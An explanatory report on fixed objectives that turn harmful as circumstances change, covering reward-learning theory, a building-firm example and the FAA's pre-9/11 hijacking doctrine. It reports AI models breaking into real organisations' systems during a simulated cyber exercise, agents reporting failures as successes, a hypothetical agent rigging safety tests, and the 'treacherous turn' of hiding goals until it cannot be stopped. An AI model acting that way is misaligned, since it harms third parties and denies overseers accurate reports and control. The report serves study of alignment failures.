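# When a Once-Correct Fixed Objective Becomes Harmful as the Strategic Environment Changes

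## What a once-correct objective is, and how it can turn harmful

An objective is a stated target that an agent is told or trained to pursue, where the agent may be a person, an army, a company or a computer program. People choose objectives to fit the circumstances they know. An objective can serve them well for years and then do damage when circumstances change, even if the objective stays the same. Institutions have long had this problem. Before 2001, airlines taught their crews to cooperate with hijackers, and from 1919, British governments planned defence spending on the assumption that no great war would come within ten years. It is now a practical problem in artificial intelligence too, because engineers train systems to pursue an objective persistently and then release them among people and other programs that keep changing.

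Office password rules are an everyday example. For years many employers made staff change their passwords every few months. The usual argument was that a thief who had copied a file of scrambled passwords would need months to work one out, and by then it would have expired. Faster computers made that argument less convincing, and people who had to keep inventing passwords tended to pick weak ones and change a digit at the end. How much the rule ever helped is open to dispute, but NIST, the US standards institute, now forbids services that follow its guidelines to demand periodic changes, and requires them to force a change only when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The habit has outlasted the reasoning behind it. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment to the institute, reported that many security professionals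 still believed it recommended expiry.

The true goal is what the people who set an objective want in the end, which in the password example is accounts without intruders. The objective, "no password older than three months", is a proxy objective because it stands in for the true goal and serves it only under certain conditions. A doctrine is an institution's standing rule for how to act in a class of situations, such as locking out anyone whose password has expired. The strategic environment consists of the other actors who matter, their aims, abilities and knowledge, and the rules under which they interact. For the employers, these actors were the thieves, who had computers, and the staff, who had limited patience for memorising passwords.

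### The formal picture

Researchers who study learning machines describe such situations with a model called the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in one of a set of states. The agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a numerical score for that step. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) uses T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) for the reward. The current state has to contain everything relevant to what comes next, so the agent can ignore how it got there. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, sometimes at random with set probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error.

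The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, so a good policy has to look past the next step. A state's reward is what it is worth in itself, while its value also includes what it is likely to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, eating them has a high reward. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the reward is low but the value is high, and an assistant that assumes she likes them will keep cooking the wrong dinners. A new password is like the vegetables in the second case, because nobody wants it for itself and its value depends entirely on what it leads to.

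What it leads to depends in turn on other people, and their behaviour sits inside the transition probabilities. With several agents the next state follows from what all of them do together. Suppose there is one other actor, who in state s picks action b with probability σ(b | s). As long as σ stays fixed, the first agent can average over it:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

*MAT-Agent* (2025) uses this kind of averaging to reduce one agent's learning among many to an ordinary single-agent problem. P looks fixed to the agent, but it depends on how the other agents behave, so it changes when their behavior changes.

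Maisonhaute and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as a small example. Always playing Paper is the best policy against an opponent who always plays Rock. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, Paper's average score per round is the probability that the opponent plays Rock minus the probability that they play Scissors. This score is 1 when the opponent always plays Rock, but it falls to 0 if they switch to playing Rock and Scissors equally often, and to −1 if they play only Scissors, even though the Paper player's policy and the rules stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change because other agents have updated their policies, even when its own policy and the underlying world have not changed.

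### Four ways for a good objective to go wrong

An objective that used to work can begin to do harm for at least four different reasons, and they call for different remedies. People tend to call the objective out of date whichever reason applies.

Sometimes the goal is still right but the proxy no longer serves it. The remedy is to write a new objective for the same goal, as NIST did with password expiry. Any proxy carries this risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) explains that a measure may correlate with the target in one reference set of situations, but this does not establish that maximizing the measure will maximize the target. It adds that not every proxy turns harmful, since the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Designers can therefore keep using proxies, provided they keep checking them. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026)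 recommends that designers stress-test their metrics, monitor them for drift and revise them after failures.

In other cases the true goal itself changes. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a hungry person who looks for food and, once fed, wants something else. A waiter who keeps bringing plates is then serving a goal the person no longer has. The paper also describes a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to see a friend and stops to mend it, but here only the immediate objective has changed, because the cyclist still wants to see the friend. Measuring the outside world won't reliably distinguish these two kinds of change, so someone has to ask the people concerned what they now want and reset the objective accordingly. A widely used AI system can complicate alignment, the agreement between what it does and what people intend, because it may itself shift the preferences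 by which people later judge it. Großmann (2026) calls this effect performative target shift in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*.

An agent can also have the right objective but an outdated policy. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents small office tasks, let them succeed once, and then changed one detail of the software without telling them. For instance, a priority of 1 might change from most urgent to least urgent. The user's request remained valid. Where the documentation did not explain the detail, outdated experience was worse than none. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with experience of the current version succeeded in all of them, and agents whose experience came from before the change succeeded in 23%. Even when the software renamed a field and the definition in front of the agent listed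 the new name, experienced agents succeeded in only about half of the tasks, and they nearly always reported their failures as successes.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found the same weakness in seven models working at the command line. They kept the instruction and the test of success fixed and broke one assumption behind a known solution, for example by making a folder read-only. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks and from 56.2% to 39.8% on another. The remedy in such cases is to relearn the policy and leave the objective alone. Training on altered environments improved results on new altered tasks. Xu and colleagues found that announcing an update barely helped. Having the agent check its result afterwards did help, but it took more than twice as many model calls.

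Then there are other actors who learn an agent's objective and turn it to their own use. An employer with a perfectly good reason to demand new passwords every quarter has also taught thieves when to send a fake reset notice. Großmann describes a larger case. Public bodies that accept comments, applications and filings have long relied on the labour of writing them to keep the numbers down, and AI makes it cheap to send enough to swamp the office. The duty to consider every submission may still be right. (If nobody means to swamp the office and people simply find it easier to write, the number of submissions has stopped measuring public concern, and the fault is back with the proxy.)

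Updating a policy once is not enough against an opponent who learns, because the opponent can learn the new policy too. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes adaptation to changing surroundings from co-evolution, in which the surroundings include other evolving agents. The remedy is to leave less to exploit by closing the loophole, penalizing its use, or becoming harder to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third wins and loses equally often on average against any opponent, but this means the player has no advantage over weak opponents. Some of the training methods the paper surveys look for a similar policy for language models, one that wins at least half the time against every rival policy.

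### Faults that look similar

An objective that was flawed from the start can seem to have once been correct, because it may produce good results until an agent finds the flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which gathers anecdotes of AI systems that met their targets in unintended ways, concludes that agents with a fixed objective often satisfy the task as defined but not as the researchers meant it. It advises developers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. A history of good results therefore does not show that an objective was ever correct. A better test is to ask what would have happened if a very capable agent had followed the objective to the letter in the original situation. If that would have served the true goal, the objective was correct and the situation has changed. If it would have caused harm even then, the objective was always flawed and the actual agent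 was not capable enough to find the flaw.

Goal misgeneralization is a different fault, in which a system learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated it in simple video games, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) concluded that a correct specification does not guarantee a correct learned goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the fault with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn almost the same reward, so training does little to favour the right goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that learned the wrong goal still runs skilfully to the corner.

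Their mathematical result shows when this can happen. In practice, training stops at a policy that scores slightly below the best possible. If mazes that separate the two goals are rarer than that tolerated shortfall (with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1), a policy can count as good enough in training and still head for the corner in every maze after release. The written objective would still score the mouse correctly, so the training has to change rather than the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversarial program choose the mazes, and it moves the cheese away from the corner for as long as the mouse ignores it. In their experiments, this made the fault less common but did not always remove it.

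The distinction matters for repairs, because a new objective does not necessarily erase an old learned goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages. Preferences for features of the first target persisted after the second stage, even where the second target lacked those features. Mazes are very different from a large commercial system, but the result is a reason for caution about fixing an outdated objective by writing a better one and training some more.

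### Hindsight, and an early statement of the worry

An act can fit the intentions and knowledge of its time and still prove wrong, a problem Großmann discusses as retrospective misalignment. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. By the standards of 2000, the act might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone who judges purely by consequences could call the system misaligned after the fact. Großmann objects that this standard can't be tested, because it explains every failure, and that it doesn't specify how long to wait before judging. Großmann wants AI to be judged the way negligence law judges acts, by what was knowable in advance, and against a target fixed beforehand.

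The argument seems right about blame, but it does not make revision less urgent. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, harmlessly as far as anyone knows, and then a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. Nobody was at fault for the original permission, but whoever leaves it in force after learning of the pathogen is making a new decision. The argument also requires anyone who claims that an objective used to be correct to show, with evidence from that time, what people knew and which alternatives they had.

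The worry about giving machines the wrong purpose goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted by Großmann, warned that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning concerns choosing the right purpose at the start. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a purpose that appears right at first and fails later. In its example, programmers train an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing its work well. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that it could get more of them by giving people heroin, and eventually by making microscopic models of smiling faces. At every stage the AI follows the same rule, choosing the available policy that scores highest on the objective. That policy is good for people when the range of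 options is narrow, but disastrous when the range is wider. Arbital also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI sees early that its objective diverges from what its programmers want and deliberately behaves well until nobody can stop it.

In Arbital's account, the usual trigger is that the agent gains new options, which in a Markov decision process means that the set of actions grows. A once-correct objective can fail even when the available actions stay the same, because other actors have changed the transition probabilities and therefore the result of each action. The smile objective was also arguably flawed from the start, though the young system lacked the options that would expose the flaw. Both kinds of failure pose the same problem for testing, which Arbital explains with barrels of balls. Random draws from one barrel give statistical guarantees about further draws from that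 barrel, but none about draws from a different one.

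## How an objective comes to depend on the situation it was written for

Objectives usually reward some of the steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. For example, a sales director who wants revenue might pay staff for making calls. The calls are worth paying for only as long as they lead to sales, so the objective contains an unstated assumption about how likely that is. If customers stop answering unknown numbers, fewer calls lead to sales, but the director still pays staff for making them.

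A program that earns nothing until the end of a long task may take a very long time to earn its first reward, so engineers add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. Marklund and colleagues recount a case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a program for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The program learned to circle the goal indefinitely.

### Mistaking value for reward

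Marklund and colleagues give this mistake an exact definition. Write r for the true reward of each state. Write V* for its value, which is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that an agent collects from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

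The constants c and k only scale and shift the scores, so they don't change the ranking of policies. The number β is the degree of conflation. When β is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and when β = 1, it is equivalent to the value function.

Their example has three states, which they call the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, with true rewards of 0, −1 and some large number M. At each step the agent can move or stay. A move from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A move from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The measure of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. The best policy is to keep moving. The worst is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which gives a reward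 of −1 at every step.

This report's own example is the manager of a building firm, who is usually looking for a plot of land. Searching earns nothing, and holding a plot costs 1 a month in interest and upkeep. Selling a finished house brings in M, and then the search starts again. The firm's owner wants profit but knows that nobody can build without land, so the owner writes a pay scheme that gives the manager some credit for every month the firm holds a plot.

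Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, however small the degree of conflation, any policy that maximises the proxy earns a true average reward of −1, the worst possible result, if M is large enough and ε small enough. The terminal goal gives a large reward, but the agent can collect it again only after another long spell in the common state. By staying at the instrumental goal, it can collect a modest proxy reward at every step. For a degree of 0.1, the proof requires M to exceed 900 and ε to be below 1/30, but the failure can occur well before these thresholds are reached.

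The theorem covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some easily revisited state has high value but low reward. They leave a general proof to later work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, whose proxies are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

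### The same objective before and after a change

The example models a once-correct objective if ε changes while the proxy stays the same. The following calculation is not in the paper but uses its states and transition probabilities. Let the true rewards be 0, −1 and 20, and let the proxy differ only at the middle state, where it gives +1. By the definition above, this is conflation of degree about 0.11 when ε is 1/15.

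A manager who keeps building spends a share 1/(1 + 2ε) of the time searching and a share ε/(1 + 2ε) in each of the other two states. The averages per step are therefore

true average = 19ε / (1 + 2ε)

proxy average = 21ε / (1 + 2ε)

A manager who finds one plot and holds on to it averages −1 in truth and +1 by the proxy, whatever ε is.

| Chance of finding a plot | Policy | Average by the proxy | True average |
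|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | keep building | 21/17 ≈ 1.24 | 19/17 ≈ 1.12 |
| 1/15 | hold the plot | 1 | −1 |
| 1/100 | keep building | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 |
| 1/100 | hold the plot | 1 | −1 |

When one search in 15 succeeds, a manager who maximises the proxy builds houses, as the owner wants. When one in 100 succeeds, the same manager under the same pay scheme keeps a plot for ever without building on it. The switch comes at ε = 1/19, where 21ε/(1 + 2ε) equals 1, so a fall from one chance in 15 to one in 20 would be enough. By the true rewards, building is the better policy at any ε above zero, so the shortage of land made the firm poorer but gave the owner no reason to want the manager to stop building.

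At 1/15, this objective was correct even for a perfectly capable manager. Its safety depended on ε, which may depend on other people. If a few new firms start bidding for every plot, ε falls, even though rival buyers were never part of the pay scheme.

The owner would also have had no warning, even after years of good results, because a manager with the true rewards and one with the proxy behave identically at every ε above 1/19. A smaller credit for holding land would only postpone the failure. With a credit of b, the switch comes at ε = b/(20 − b), so a credit of 0.1 fails once ε drops below 1/199. One remedy is the kind of reward shaping that Andrew Ng and others worked out in 1999, which Marklund and colleagues cite because it preserves the ranking of policies. The manager would receive the credit on acquiring a plot and lose it on giving the plot up, so continuing to hold the plot would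 earn nothing. But the owner has to realise that holding land is only a means before deciding to give the credit this way.

### Why learning from people's choices has the same fault

Engineers often have a program learn a reward function from human choices instead of writing one by hand. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the program looks for a reward function that gives the clips they preferred a higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that people look ahead when they choose. In their model, a person judging a clip counts both the rewards within it and the value of the state in which it ends.

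Suppose two clips start in the same state and last one step. The shared starting point cancels out, so the person's preference depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. Because the program assumes that people judge by reward, it attributes that whole difference to reward. By Theorem 2, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which means β is 1.

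For the building firm at ε = 1/15, the learned score for holding a plot would be about 16.8 higher than the score for searching, and the score for a sale about 18.9 higher. Holding a plot is an expense of 1 a month, but it now scores nearly as well as selling a house. An agent that maximises these scores keeps holding its first plot from the start, so this objective was never correct. A once-correct objective needs a weaker mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect a mixture when the clips are longer. The figure of 16.8 also depends on ε, because the people who made the comparisons were judging how hard it would be to find another plot, which makes their view of the land market part of the objective.

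The evidence from trained systems comes mostly from games. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study of Atari games in which an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward gave it credit for nearly reaching the key. They also give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that earned reward for each short success, and lost the patient once the treatment worked, might never ask the patient to resist for more than a minute.

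A broader result holds whether or not people look ahead. Suppose an action leads to outcomes A and B equally often, and the training data reflect only the action's average reward. A reward of 1 for each outcome then fits the data as well as a reward of 11 for A and −9 for B. If A's probability rises to nine in ten, the average remains 1 under the first reward function but becomes 9 under the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that such data leave a learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities differ from those in training. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a reward learned using any of the standard models of human behaviour is not guaranteed to produce the right policy after such a change, although a change in the starting state alone does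 no harm.

These theorems show only that success isn't guaranteed, and a learner with sensible prior assumptions may still do well. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an observer cannot identify the reward by watching one expert in one environment, but can identify it up to a constant by watching several experts who pursue the same reward under different transition probabilities. For example, someone who had watched builders through both a glut and a shortage of land could tell that they wanted land only for the houses.

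### Reading an objective as evidence

If a written objective depends on the circumstances its author had in mind, an agent could take them into account when interpreting it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, over dirt paths where possible and grass where necessary. She forgets about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. Her reward function therefore gives no useful guidance about lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive into some.

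Their method rests on one assumption, that designers tend to pick rewards which produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. As a formula,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(κ · A)

where A is the true reward that an agent would earn in the training environment by following the written one, and κ expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this into probabilities for the true reward. In a world without lava, a reward that penalises lava and a reward that ignores it lead to the same behaviour. Alice's choice is therefore no evidence either way, and the robot should consider both possible. To act on this uncertainty, it samples several candidate rewards and picks the route that does best under the worst of them.

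The same reasoning also solves the building firm's problem. At ε = 1/15, any score below 1.25 for holding a plot leads to the same behaviour, so a manager who reads the pay scheme as evidence cannot tell whether the owner's true score is +1 or −1. The difference matters once land becomes scarce. Holding a plot might score as low as −1 a month, while building earns at least 0.19 under either reading, so a cautious manager keeps building.

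Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Where the robot could recognise each terrain type directly, it reliably avoided the lava. It also avoided a trap in which two sensors whose readings had always matched began to differ, heading for the target where the readings still matched. It did less well when it relied on terrain labels from a classifier trained only on the familiar types, since the classifier could label lava as the target.

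A drawback of the method is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including, in the paper's example, a giant pot of gold. The method also works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. The experiments introduced new terrain and misleading sensors, but no rivals who adapt to the robot's caution.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the agent has to know the written reward, the alternatives from which the designer chose it, and how an agent would behave under each in the training environment before it can start. An engineer can record all this when writing the reward, but it may be missing for an old objective. If an institution has followed a doctrine for thirty years, its files may contain the rule but little about the conditions it was meant for. A designer who expects change can supply better evidence from the start. *Simplifying Reward Design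 through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which gives the example of a driving reward written for clear weather, has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats all of these rewards as observations of one true reward.

### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) doubts that any fixed statement of values will keep a highly autonomous AI system in line with what people want, whether that statement is a reward function, a list of written principles or a learned model of human preferences. Spizzirri argues that the trouble begins with closure, "the moment a specification ceases to update from the process it governs".

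The argument has three premises. The first, from David Hume, is that facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose. The second is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, which implies that no single reward function can represent them completely. The third is that a capable system changes the world it works in, until the concepts in its instructions no longer mean what they did. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must obtain its users' consent before it takes important steps. Over time, it becomes a companion they trust so much that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. It still obtains consent as its designers defined it, but the designers had no reason to ask whether the relationship itself was producing the consent.

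Each difficulty has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that these remedies undermine one another in a closed system. More data on people's choices helps less if those choices express conflicting values. Keeping several objectives to reflect that conflict helps less if the meaning of the objectives changes. Regular retraining doesn't solve the problem, because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates.

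The building firm example tests the claim about closure. The firm's pay scheme was closed from the day the owner wrote it, but it did no harm until the chance of finding a plot fell below one in 19. If the owner had written down the true rewards, the scheme could have stayed closed forever, and no change in ε would have turned it against the firm. The harm required both a flaw in the scheme and a change in the land market, and closure left the flaw in place when the market changed.

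Only the last premise is about change. Hume's and Berlin's problems are as hard for a system that updates every day as for one that never does, and Spizzirri accepts that updating does not solve them. The claim that every fixed encoding will eventually stop fitting the world rests mainly on hypothetical cases such as the trusted assistant, and some mismatches will be too small to matter. The paper also cites experiments in which AI models misbehaved more once they had tools and could act for themselves. But it classes all the main current methods as closed, so the experiments had no open system for comparison and cannot show that closure was the cause.

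Spizzirri acknowledges most of this. The paper does not claim to rule out a closed method that nobody has yet thought of, and it calls its prediction "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty". It says closed specifications are often adequate for narrow tools that people monitor, and it warns that an open system's values could drift or be manipulated. Its most practical contribution is probably a distinction between four things that can stop changing: a system's parameters, its objective, the human oversight of it, and the concepts it uses to interpret its values. A company that retrains its model every week may be changing only the parameters.

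### When a wrong objective brings catastrophe

The building firm's loss is limited because the worst the manager can do is pay for an idle plot. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine when a wrong objective leads to far worse outcomes. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them, and measure results against two benchmarks.

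Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the best average result a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of a highly capable agent pursuing a target unrelated to anyone's wishes. The agent would succeed, and the world it produced might be unrecognisable. A catastrophe in this sense requires competence, because an incompetent agent cannot move the world far from where it started.

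Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's wishes that an objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because any one safe outcome the designer identifies may turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs alternatives. The designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable, and a change in circumstances can force the agent to fall back on low-ranked outcomes that the designer never compared.

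Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent can reduce the number by loosening the limits. It can also keep passing the tests by altering the simulator. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Each loophole is easy to close once someone notices it, but they argue that there are too many to list in advance. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of them.

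How alarming the theorem is depends on its inputs. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the benchmark for an arbitrary target contributes 0.001, and p is one in a million. The bound is then about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many digital photographs. Meeting this minimum would not guarantee a safe objective, but the theorem would no longer rule one out. The bound reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are an extremely small share of all outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but someone who objects to one blackout will object to nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into groups of equal worth and argue that the number of groups needed would still be enormous. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

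Another of their results, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. Under a mild condition, even an objective containing very little information can produce better results than the harmless benchmark if the agent does not optimise it too hard. An objective can therefore become dangerous merely because its agent becomes more capable, as in Arbital's example of the AI that produces smiles. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its starting point or by stopping training early. The theorems assume that the designer sets the objective once, at the start. The paper leaves open whether continual updating would avert catastrophe and whether systems that developers train and then freeze are safe.

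### A simulated exercise that reached real systems

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models acted on the real internet to pursue a goal meant for a simulation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes tests in which each model received a fictional scenario and had to break into another machine to retrieve secret information. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and their instructions put no limits on where they could search. A misconfiguration had left the internet available, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

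An instruction to get the information by any route is reasonable inside a sealed exercise, because the isolation protects everyone outside it. The people who set the task relied on the test environment to enforce an essential restriction instead of writing it into the objective. Anthropic thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were part of the exercise. At that point, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had kept working on their assigned task and mostly seemed to believe that the systems they found were simulated.

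Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated September 9, adds a fourth incident and concludes that the company's earlier report relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers restarted the original runs from partway through and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5 behaved in much the same way when they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had originally stopped on its own when it realised where it was, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

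Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, by which it means that the models read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the assigned one or tried to conceal what it had done. These are a company's findings about its own products, from four incidents and seven runs, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. (A separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, differs in an important respect: as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, the model there had internet access by design.)

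The September findings suggest that, at least for Mythos 5, the problem went beyond misinformation and accurate instructions would not be enough to fix it. An agent in the middle of a task is often the first to see signs that the task no longer fits its surroundings, but its commitment to the task can distort how it interprets those signs. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Anthropic found that the model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated.

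## What changes when a new kind of actor appears

Before September 2001, US airlines taught their crews to accommodate hijackers' demands, land the aircraft safely, and leave the rest to the police or the military. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved this doctrine, known as the Common Strategy. The 9/11 Commission describes it in *Adaptation*, a section of its 2004 report. According to *The Four Flights*, a statement by the commission's staff, airlines also taught crews to stall and not to fight or negotiate with hijackers.

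The FAA developed the strategy with the airlines and the FBI in the early 1980s, drawing on scores of hijackings since the 1960s. Most hijackers had wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. One FAA official told the Commission that "suicide wasn't in the game plan". The FAA's training material contained no guidance for crews on what to do if hijackers became violent.

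The evidence for cooperation was reasonable but weaker than it looked. Hijackers who want to bargain take a long time, so long hijackings would tend to end peacefully even if the crew's behaviour made no difference. Still, a hijacker who wants to trade hostages for something needs them alive, and a crew that starts a fight in the air puts everyone at risk. The true goal was to keep people alive, and cooperation served it well against hijackers of this kind.

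On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda seized four airliners to crash them into buildings. They had no use for living hostages once they controlled the aircraft. The crews' instructions were still to cooperate with hijackers, but cooperation no longer protected the people on board.

### What the FAA had considered

The FAA had officially considered the possibility of suicide hijacking by March 1998, according to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*. In August 1999, FAA intelligence analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main ways Osama bin Laden might use a hijacked plane. They judged it unlikely because "it does not offer an opportunity for dialogue", according to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the Commission's report. They reasoned that bin Laden wanted to free the imprisoned cleric Omar Abdel Rahman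 and others, and would need hostages to exchange for them. In 2000 and early 2001, the FAA told airlines and airports that it fortunately had no indication that any group was considering such an attack.

The 1999 argument was close to circular because the analysts assumed that al-Qaeda would want to bargain, which was the point in doubt. They had some grounds for this, since a December 1998 intelligence report had linked bin Laden to a plan to hijack a plane and free prisoners. But the report did not rule out other plans.

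Some earlier cases suggested otherwise. Jane Garvey, who ran the FAA from 1997 to 2002, recalls one in her testimony to the Commission, *Statement of Jane Garvey* (2003). In 1987, a dismissed airline employee used his staff credentials to get past screening, killed his former supervisor on board and brought the aircraft down. The authorities responded by tightening control of staff credentials. In 1994, Algerian hijackers seized an Air France airliner. The Commission thinks they probably meant to blow it up over Paris or possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower, though Garvey dismisses the Eiffel Tower theory as unconfirmed. In 1999, an EgyptAir pilot probably crashed his aircraft into the Atlantic on purpose. Officials could treat each case as a separate problem, so none counted as a failure of the Common Strategy.

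Garvey's defence is that a regulator has limited resources and can always imagine more attacks than it can prevent. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings. The FAA could also adapt quickly when it had good information. After the 1995 discovery of a plot to bomb up to twelve American airliners over the Pacific, it ordered new security measures, then changed them when it saw the plotters change their plans. The police eventually broke up the plot.

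The FAA had no way to act on a threat that was only possible. The Commission found that, without a recent incident or "specific and credible" evidence of a plot, the agency's leaders turned to other concerns. This standard was good enough against the Pacific bombers, because investigators had found their plans. But if plotters kept their secret, the training would stay the same until after the first attack.

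### Several defences with one assumption

The FAA relied on several layers of security so that no single failure would be fatal. Layers protect well when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of four barriers fails one time in ten, an attacker gets past all of them once in ten thousand attempts when the failures are independent, but once in ten when all four fail in the same circumstances.

Other parts of the American system had also been designed for attackers who wanted to live. A computer program that looked for risky passengers flagged about half of the nineteen hijackers. The rules then required airline staff only to scan their checked bags for explosives or keep the bags off the aircraft until the owners had boarded. Waiting for the owner helps against a bomber who plans to stay behind, but not against one who is willing to die.

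The armed forces had a similar problem. If the FAA asked for help with a hijacking, fighters were to follow the airliner from five miles behind and report what it did. The 9/11 Commission concludes that this procedure presumed a traditional hijacking, with enough time to pass requests up the chain of command. The procedure was partly NORAD's, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada. NORAD's mission covered attacks from both inside and outside North America, but the two countries had created it to stop Soviet bombers, and its commanders came to see their job as watching for attacks from abroad. Before 2001, planners suggested adding a hijacked airliner from overseas that would crash into the Pentagon to an exercise about a war in Korea, but they dropped the idea as too unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject.

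### How likely a suicidal hijacker has to be

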